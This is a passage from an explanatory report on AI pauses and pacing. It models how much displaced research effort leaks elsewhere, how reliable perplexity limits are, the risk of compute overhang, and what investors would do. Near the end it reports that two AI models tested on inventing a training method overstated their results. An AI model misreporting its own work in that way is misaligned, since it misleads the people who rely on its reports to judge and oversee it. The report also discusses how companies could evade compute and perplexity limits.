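| Research spending | 0.14 | 89% | 0.2 years |
| Researchers, with computing unchanged | 0.3 | 78% | 0.4 years |
| Researchers, using the chess value | 0.4 | 72% | 0.6 years |
| All effort, using the square root | 0.5 | 66% | 0.7 years |
| Researchers and computing together | 0.6 | 61% | 0.8 years |
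| Researchers, using the whole-economy value | 0.75 | 54% | 0.9 years |

The square root, an exponent of 0.5, is a reasonable middle value for a rule that displaces both people and chips. Forethought also cites interviews in which AI researchers expected to progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing. That implies an exponent of about 0.22 for computing alone, and adding 0.3 for the researchers gives roughly 0.5. But all these values rest on assumptions, surveys or data from other fields.

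Past data can't easily show the net effect of a narrow restriction, because most studies measure a different quantity, the "returns to research effort", or r. This is the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles when the total research put into it doubles. It equals λ divided by β, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts r at about 0.83 for computer chess. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. The uncertainty is very wide. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) gives a range of 0.46 to 3.67 for reinforcement learning, a branch of AI.

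Even a precise value of r would not determine λ, because λ can be estimated from historical data only in combination with other unknowns, as Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. For example, r is 1.2 if λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, and also if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. Both pairs fit the same long-run record, but the first puts the base case at 78% of normal speed and the second at 61%.

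Trammell says researchers have barely studied how well research effort runs in parallel. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much further the larger groups get in a fixed time. The result might not carry over to people, because agents can share code and experiment logs without years of training.

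*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives another way to convert lost research effort into a delay. It measures progress by the length of software task that an AI model can complete half of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In its model, halving the growth of research computing halves the growth of that length, or cuts it by about 45% if companies keep hiring at their usual rate. OpenAI's spending projections imply slower growth in computing from about 2028, which moves the forecast arrival of AI models that can do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033.

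Their result shows that when a restriction slows the growth of effort, rather than removing a fixed share of it, the restricted work falls further behind every year, so a single value of E would understate the long-run effect. Their model also treats computing as the only limit on new methods, so it leaves out any gain from AI systems doing more of the research.

### Which inputs have evidence behind them?

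The share that the rule stops, c, is the easiest input to estimate, because it depends on the rule's wording and on records that companies keep. It can be small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, the ones that produce the models it releases. A rule that stopped only those runs would have a c of about 0.1, measured by computing. With the other inputs at their base-case values, the net cut would be 7%. Enforcement can lower c, as the exemptions in the 2014 gain-of-function pause did, or raise it, as when Anthropic switched off two models for everyone.

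The evidence points to a higher relocation value for computing than for people. Only 13 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers in the United States left over six years, though no ban was pushing them out. Bitcoin's computing power returned to its old level within about six months of China's ban, and Chinese AI developers rent foreign chips without moving anyone. The base value of 0.25 is a compromise between the two, and a careful estimate would treat them separately.

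Evidence on the productivity of relocated researchers, p, is mixed. Chemists who returned to China outperformed similar chemists who stayed in the United States, but life scientists who returned fell behind those who stayed. A value of 0.7 is plausible for a country with fewer chips, but p could exceed 1 in a country with generous funding.

The Argo AI case gives a rough lower limit on redirection. About 30% of the company's staff are known to have joined two employers doing similar work, and the rest are unaccounted for, so the redirection value of 0.5 is partly a guess. The pivot penalty is only weak evidence that q is below 1, especially for short moves within AI.

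Spillback is the weakest input because nobody has measured it, though there is some evidence on how it might work. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others in which methods for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few changes that help more as training runs grow. If so, researchers confined to small projects would discover less of what the largest models need, which would keep k low.

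However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that the large-scale methods may have come first because developers kept getting more computing. With a fixed supply, the same people might look for and find different methods, much as Chinese research turned towards efficiency after the American chip controls. Chan and colleagues add that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and may get better at it.

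### How much spillback can a restriction tolerate?

Since k is so uncertain, it helps to ask how large it can be before the restriction misses its target. Rearranging the formula gives the break-even value:

k = [(E − 1 + c) / c − a × p] / (b × q)

Suppose the target is to halve the effort on the restricted line, so that E = 0.5. With the other base-case values, the break-even value of k is exactly 0.5, so the restriction meets its target only if less than half of the redirected work feeds back. The wider agreement raises the break-even value to 0.61.

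In the base case, the net cut in effort is 66% with no spillback (k = 0) and 34% if k is 1. This rule therefore couldn't cut effort by three-quarters, even if every redirected researcher did work useless to the restricted line. A government with that target would have to stop more of the work at the start or prevent more relocation. If λ is 0.5, losing one year of progress out of two also requires a three-quarters cut.

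The higher the spillback (k), the more of the original work a rule has to stop to achieve the same reduction in effort. To halve effort, it has to stop 71% if k is 0.3 and 99% if k is 0.8.

### What does the formula leave out?

When a restriction leaves demand unmet, the work becomes more profitable for anyone who can still do it, which can draw in newcomers. Bitcoin miners outside China had this incentive to expand after China's 2021 mining ban. If newcomers replaced a tenth of the stopped effort, E in the base case would rise from 0.436 to 0.516, and the net cut would shrink to 48%.

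Displaced researchers can lower pay in nearby fields, which lets employers there hire more of them with the same budget. If the rule left some work on the restricted line legal, pay for that work would fall too, so an estimate of E based on spending would overstate how much work has stopped.

The formula measures effort, but governments usually care about risk. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) describes how a ban on Bitcoin mining can raise total emissions if miners move to dirtier electricity. An AI developer could likewise move somewhere with weaker safety rules. In the base case, relocated work would have to be about five times as risky per unit of effort as the original work for the restriction to increase total risk. Most relocated work is unlikely to be that much riskier, though an experiment with a dangerous pathogen in a poorly run laboratory might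 be.

In the standard economic equation, a field that slows down also uses up its easy ideas more slowly, so it has more of them left to help it catch up. Suppose effort would otherwise have tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, and λ is 0.5. The equation then puts the base case about 0.47 years behind after two years of restriction, instead of 0.68. If all the displaced effort came back on the day the restriction ended, the gap would shrink to about seven weeks over the next two years, because the field would by then be doing far more research than it had lost. Chips that had piled up during the restriction (compute overhang) could speed up the recovery.

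Displaced effort may not come back. Cruise's engineers could resume their old work after 18 months, but Argo AI had shut down, and Europe's crop biotechnology companies had mostly moved their research elsewhere. Skills learned by working together are hard to rebuild once a team breaks up, so a longer restriction would leave a larger gap than the calculation above implies.

Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. As that share grows, counting displaced people will become a poorer guide to displaced effort, and the chips will matter more. Slower progress would also mean AI systems that are worse at research, which would slow progress further. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration on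 its own, though it seems to be strengthening. In Tadepalli's simulations, which project recent trends, it becomes strong enough 49% of the time. If it does, a restriction imposed early could slow progress much more than the square root suggests, and catch-up would be slower.

### How do economists estimate carbon leakage?

Climate economists have made a similar calculation for more than two decades. They define the leakage rate as the rise in emissions in unregulated regions divided by the fall in the regulated one, as the UK government's *Carbon leakage prospects under Phase III of the EU ETS and beyond* explains. The equivalent for an AI restriction is the share of the stopped effort that reappears, a × p + b × q × k. In the base case it is 29.5%, with 17.5 percentage points from relocation and 12 from redirected work. The net cut is the gross cut multiplied by the share that doesn't leak,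 or 80% × 70.5% ≈ 56%.

By coincidence, that is close to the average in models of carbon leakage. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 25 modelling studies whose leakage rates ran from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. A negative rate means emissions also fell outside the regulated region, for example because cleaner technology spread.

Leakage estimates vary partly with the size of the group that acts. Each additional 10% of world emissions that a scheme covers lowers the modelled leakage rate by nearly five percentage points. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cites an estimate of 10.5% for the Kyoto Protocol, which many rich countries joined. Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart's *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) estimates about 70% for Denmark acting alone. If a small country's AI restriction leaked at that rate,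 a gross cut of 80% would leave a net cut of 24%. Border tariffs and subsidies reduce modelled leakage by about nine percentage points, but don't eliminate it.

Studies of what happened after the rules took effect show more mixed results. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect on international trade in goods, but a clear one on where companies invested. Many models leave out this effect on investment because they assume that capital can't move between countries. The effect fits the venture capital data from Europe. Relocation after an AI restriction is therefore better measured by where developers put new data centres and teams, since counts of emigrants could miss most of it.

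Companies don't always respond to a restriction by moving activity to places it doesn't cover. Firms covered by emissions schemes in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama also cut emissions at sites outside the schemes. Similarly, Waymo restricted freeway driving nationwide after California's ban.

The comparison with carbon emissions is limited because many developers can use the same discovery. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so a tonne emitted abroad offsets only one tonne avoided at home. If a small relocated team discovers a training method, every developer that learns of it can use it. Even a low relocation rate could therefore preserve much of the progress that the restriction was meant to delay, if the team publishes its work. Counting the researchers who relocate would not measure this effect.

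## Would a pause on the largest AI training runs push effort into other AI work?

Developers train a large AI model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of documents. In the second stage, which relies on reinforcement learning (RL), developers reward it for good results on tasks such as writing code or solving science problems. They can also improve a finished model by giving it more computing time for each question. A pause on the largest training runs would mainly stop bigger pretraining runs. The affected companies already do the other kinds of work, so most of the displaced effort could move there easily.

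Many people in the field now talk about "pacing" AI instead of pausing it. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development (Lifland, Halstead et al., *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht thinks halting AI and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. He prefers pacing, which means choosing a speed and adjusting it, but says nobody knows yet how to do that in practice. Under either approach, a rule has to limit something that officials can measure, and the choice of what to limit largely determines where the effort goes.

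### What a pause could limit

| What the rule limits | Nearest work it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Computing used in a single training run | RL, more computing time per question, methods that need less computing |
| Measured capability | Any skill that the measure misses |
| Research on self-improving AI | Research led by people who use AI as an assistant |
| Algorithm research as a whole | Products built on existing models, safety research, other sciences |

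A limit on computing is the easiest to check, because large runs need large data centres, but it weakens with time. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who kept to a fixed limit for two years could train a model that would have needed eight times as much computing at the start, so a regulator would have to cut the limit to an eighth to keep capability constant. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, suggests limits that tighten over time.

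A limit on measured capability avoids this problem, because it applies however the developer reached that level. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator who prefers such a measure to a limit on computing, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from greater efficiency. But a capability limit depends on accurate measurement, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to test. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that the Claude Mythos Preview model could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what its tasks could measure. A developer could exceed a limit set above that level before anyone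 could show it.

Some members of the US Congress want to restrict self-improving AI directly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress, but neither proposal is law.

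Under the broad bill, displaced researchers could work on specialised AI systems or move to other fields or countries. The narrower ban would leave them a much closer substitute. The work of a researcher directing a team of AI coding agents is nearly the same as that of an AI system supervised by a researcher, so the law would have to define the line between them.

A limit on all algorithm research would leave the fewest substitutes within AI, but it would be the hardest to enforce, because experiments need far fewer chips than a large training run. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be sure nobody was doing this research in secret would be frightening.

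*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's chips that it uses for research on more capable models. In the paper's example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Safeguards and other kinds of research each rise from 4% to 11%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapidly accelerating progress as AI improves itself, by about a year.

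This kind of rule both displaces chips and influences where they go, but it depends on auditors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that a company could evade almost any limit of this sort by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

### A limit on perplexity

The latest proposal for a limit on measured capability came from OpenAI, whose chief scientist argued in November 2026 for tracking "perplexity" (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives each a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Pachocki proposed that developers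 agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures and offered to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that loss does not depend on RL. A limit on loss would therefore give companies a reason to get more out of RL, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train models, as Lorica summarises the reply in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

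Companies have already made large gains through reinforcement learning (RL). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 models had roughly the same loss, Lorica notes, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from RL. The scores appear to be on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by 14 points per year after the first "reasoning" models, which rely heavily on RL, appeared in September 2024. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year and a half of progress at that rate. Because the two models had roughly the same loss, a limit on perplexity would have allowed the entire gain.

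Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under such a limit. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a line that predicts index score from perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. By this estimate, about 52% of the usual pace would remain, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

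Ivanov doubts that the result carries over to the leading companies under a real limit. The estimate could be too low, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more people and chips into RL. It could also be too high, because developers of downloadable models sometimes train on the answers of stronger private models, and a limit would hold back those stronger models too. Even so, the estimate is the closest thing to a measurement of spillback within AI, and it suggests that a cap on pretraining alone would lose about half of its effect.

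Companies could also make perplexity a less reliable measure of capability. A model that gives zero probability to every word containing the letter Z has infinite perplexity on text that includes such words, yet it could be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) use this example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* to argue for technical auditors who would inspect training data and methods. They think auditors would catch a trick this obvious but might find subtler changes hard to classify.

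Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies, because their models split text into tokens (whole words or parts of words) differently. If two models predict a word equally well, but one treats it as a single token and the other as two, the second has half the loss per token because it spreads the same uncertainty over two predictions. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. This is easier to fix than gaming, since Ivanov adjusted for it in his own comparison.

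Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite these faults because it would slow development and create a standard that people could extend. They worry more that RL alone could turn an existing pretrained model into an AI researcher better than any human. That system could probably go on to build smarter AI under the same perplexity limit.

### Would a narrow pause backfire?

Some critics think a pause could leave the world worse off than no pause. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) assumed that any realistic pause would cover only some countries and leave out chip research. Belrose predicted that the least cautious researchers would join laboratories in other countries, perhaps by working remotely, and that other people would run illegal projects on rented foreign chips. Legal developers would look for gaps in the definition of a restricted model, for example by building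 one with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and using them more efficiently.

Belrose also expected a "compute overhang", in which better and cheaper chips accumulate during a pause and developers use them all at once when it ends. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought doubled about every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold over a ten-year pause. Models might then improve too quickly for anyone to find and correct the faults of one generation before the next arrived.

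The hardware part of the overhang would be modest after a short pause. Over two years, the computing a dollar buys would rise by a factor of about 1.7. Training methods would contribute more if research on them stayed legal. If the computing needed for training halved three times, that would add a factor of eight, for a combined gain of about 14 times before counting new data centres. Most of this progress would have come without the pause, but it would arrive in one step when the pause ended.

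Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that nearly every way of slowing AI builds up a similar overhang, or capacity for faster progress later. A company that moves chips from research to serving customers can move them back, and one that delays releasing its models has stronger ones ready. Unused training methods could also leak to developers outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues think an overhang is harmful on balance only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the delay gained, and that lifting the limits gradually would reduce the jump. They would prefer a limit that also covered research on pretraining methods, so that fewer unused methods accumulated.

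*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* gives a reason for caution about pausing software improvements. In its simple model, reducing unused investment, hardware or software increases the other two. If very advanced AI is only a few years away, such a pause can raise the top speed of the later acceleration, because developers would start it with enough chips to run more AI systems as researchers.

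Chip supply limits how far AI capabilities could jump after a pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* cites the recent hardware shortage as strong evidence that a pause would not remove all the obstacles to superintelligence at once. A developer who had better methods after a pause would still have to wait for chips, build data centres and find electricity.

Katja Grace and Carlsmith both dispute the assumption that other countries would race ahead. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace questions whether AI development has to work like an arms race. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does. If the rival is racing, racing too looks sensible. But if the risk is only 10% when neither races, a country that races alone raises it to 50%. Each country then has a reason to hold back as long as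 the other does.

Carlsmith accepts that the argument fails for a government that doesn't believe in the danger. Such a government would see a foreign pause as a chance to recruit people and attract data centres. How much effort relocates therefore depends partly on what other governments believe about the risk, and a formula based on past migration can't account for those beliefs.

Belrose also argued that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and would learn little during a pause that left them with GPT-4. A pause starting now would leave them with far stronger models. Carlsmith thinks the main purpose of any pause should be to allow research on real AI systems, and imagines a series of checks at each new level of capability instead of one long halt.

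### Do moratoria end soon or last for ever?

The size of the overhang depends on how long a pause lasts. Barnett (2023) argues in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that moratoria tend either to end quickly or to become effectively permanent. His examples of lasting ones include the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that pass to future generations, and the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which a treaty made law in 1963.

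The biological cases fit this division only loosely. The US limit on stem cell funding ended after nearly eight years. The 2014 pause on gain-of-function funding ended after three years, but a broader one followed in 2025.

The Soviet Union broke the 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing in 1961, and the United States then resumed testing too. The 1963 treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout, which was a large part of its purpose. But it left underground tests legal, and the nuclear powers that had signed it continued them for decades, so the treaty redirected weapons development instead of stopping it. A limit on the largest training runs could likewise stop those runs while AI development continues in forms the limit doesn't cover.

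Barnett's claim also weakens the overhang argument. If a pause is permanent, developers never get to suddenly use what has accumulated, unless governments become unable to enforce it. A very short pause leaves little time for anything to accumulate. The risk of a sudden jump is greatest when a pause lasts several years and then ends abruptly, whether by decision or because someone breaks the agreement.

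### Can researchers make up for lost compute with ideas?

If a pause cut off computing but left researchers free to work, its effect would depend on how well researchers' work can replace computing. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company that wants the most research for its money will use σ% more computing per researcher. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and a company can make up for losing one by adding more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one limits the research.

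A standard formula connects σ to research output:

output = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

K is computing and L is research labour, each relative to its normal level, and the formula weights them equally. The table shows what happens when computing falls to a tenth of its normal level, using illustrative values of σ.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with the same researchers | Researchers needed to restore normal output |
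|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 2.8 times as many |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many |
| 0.5 | 18% | No number is enough |
| Close to 0 | 10% | No number is enough |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, is 0.5, even an unlimited supply of researchers would raise output to only 20% of normal, so a pause that actually removed computing would be hard to get around. If σ is 2, a company could recover by hiring people or moving them from other projects.

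*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and research labour, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It reaches opposite answers depending on how computing is measured. When all research computing is counted alike, the companies bought much more of it per researcher as it became cheaper, which makes computing and labour substitutes. The second measure assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and counts how many experiments of that size a company could afford. That number per researcher hardly responded to cost, which makes computing and labour complements.

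The disagreement is therefore about whether experiments on small models show what will work on large ones. Researchers with few chips can still make progress if a method that improves a small model nearly always improves a large one, but not if many methods show their value only at full size. Four companies over ten years provide too little data to settle this, and the companies also changed in many other ways in that time.

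A limit on the size of single training runs could also speed up research on methods for models of the permitted size, even if computing and labour are complements. If the largest legal model stays the same size, experiments no longer have to grow to keep up with it, so each year's new chips can run more of them. The limit would help less with the much larger models that developers would want to build after the pause, since nobody could test the methods at that scale.

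Some estimates suggest that better algorithms can quickly make up for less computing power. At the rate Carlsmith cites, a developer with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power could match it in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. The rate is uncertain. The computing power needed for a given result could halve every five to 14 months, so the developer with a tenth could take anywhere from 1.4 to 3.9 years.

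But developers found those efficiency gains while their supply of chips was growing rapidly, so the gains reflect both new ideas and more computing. Carlsmith expects methods to improve more slowly if a pause reduces the computing available for experiments, though AI systems that do research could counteract this slowdown. The gains that Ivanov measured at fixed perplexity also can't be credited to ideas alone, because RL uses a great deal of computing.

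Chinese developers have faced something closer to a real shortage under the American chip controls. They have focused more on efficiency but still look for chips abroad, so new ideas have evidently not fully replaced computing power. The evidence as a whole suggests that ideas would make up for part of the lost computing over two or three years, and for much less if a rule also limited the chips available for experiments.

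### What investors might do

In May 2026, Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, modelled the financial effects of a pause. He imagined an international agency that imposes strict limits for two years from the start of 2028. In his central case, spending on AI training falls by 90% and capabilities improve at a fifth of the normal speed.

McCluskey assumes that much of the displaced spending would go to other uses. In his scenario, cheaper computing leads people to run existing models more, so AI companies' revenue falls only 2% in 2028, to $911 billion. Without the pause, it would have been $1.52 trillion. He also expects robotics to keep almost all of its momentum, because AI training would stop competing with it for resources.

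Owners of AI companies would still lose a great deal. The table shows his central estimates of the change in market value.

| Sector | Immediately | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI developers | −69% | −64% |
| Chip companies | −56% | −50% |
| Large cloud companies | −34% | −24% |
| AI applications | −44% | −34% |
| S&P 500 companies outside AI | −12% | −1% |

In this model, companies outside AI recover almost completely within a year, as one would expect if investors moved their money to the next-best opportunity. AI developers recover very little. A venture fund that had put most of its money into one of them would have much less to invest elsewhere, so some of the money displaced by a pause would be lost to falling valuations before anyone could redirect it.

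In McCluskey's model, the length of the pause has little effect on share prices. The S&P 500 index of large American companies falls by 27.5% for a one-year pause and 29.6% for a four-year one. Investors respond more to the regulation they expect afterwards, which in his central case halves the rate of AI improvement after the pause. The index falls by 24.5% if that regulation is weak and 30.3% if it is aggressive. If that is right, a government that wants investors to keep funding related AI work could do more by explaining the rules that would follow the pause than by shortening it.

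These figures depend heavily on what investors would have expected without a pause. McCluskey assumes they would have expected economic growth to rise to 30% a year by 2040, so they have a lot to lose from one. Investors with more ordinary expectations would lose less, and might not have put so much into AI.

### When AI agents do the research

An AI agent can switch from testing pretraining methods to testing RL methods with only new instructions, whereas a biologist who changes subject needs years to regain the same standing. If agents do much of a company's research, a pause on one line would redirect their work within hours. The work could return just as quickly when the pause ended, which would make the overhang larger and more sudden.

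AI agents also add to the uses for chips freed by a pause on large training runs, which can run experiments or the agents that design them. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that more computing increasingly means more automated researchers as well as more experiments, and that the United States, with about nine times China's computing, therefore has room to slow down. By the same reasoning, a pause on large runs alone would give developers spare computing for the closest substitute still allowed.

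A pause might free only a little computing capacity at first. If final training runs use about 10% of a company's research computing, as in one estimate for OpenAI in 2024, stopping them would leave about 11% more for its other research. The larger effect would come later, as the company received new chips that it could not use to train bigger models.

Human researchers might find ways around a shortage of chips, but agents need chips to run. A chip that runs an agent isn't available for that agent's experiments, so adding agents would help little if experiments are the bottleneck, as in the second version of Whitfill and Wu's estimate. As agents take over research, a limit on a company's total research computing would become more effective because it would restrict both labour and equipment. The limit would also become easier to evade, because the company could sell computing to customers,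 some of whom could use it to run their own research agents.

AI agents still fall well short of replacing human researchers. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

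AI agents are much better at the engineering around new research ideas than at coming up with them, and AI already completes about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. So for now, a company could quickly reassign the chips and routine work that a pause displaced. It would still depend on human researchers for new methods, and they would take longer to move.
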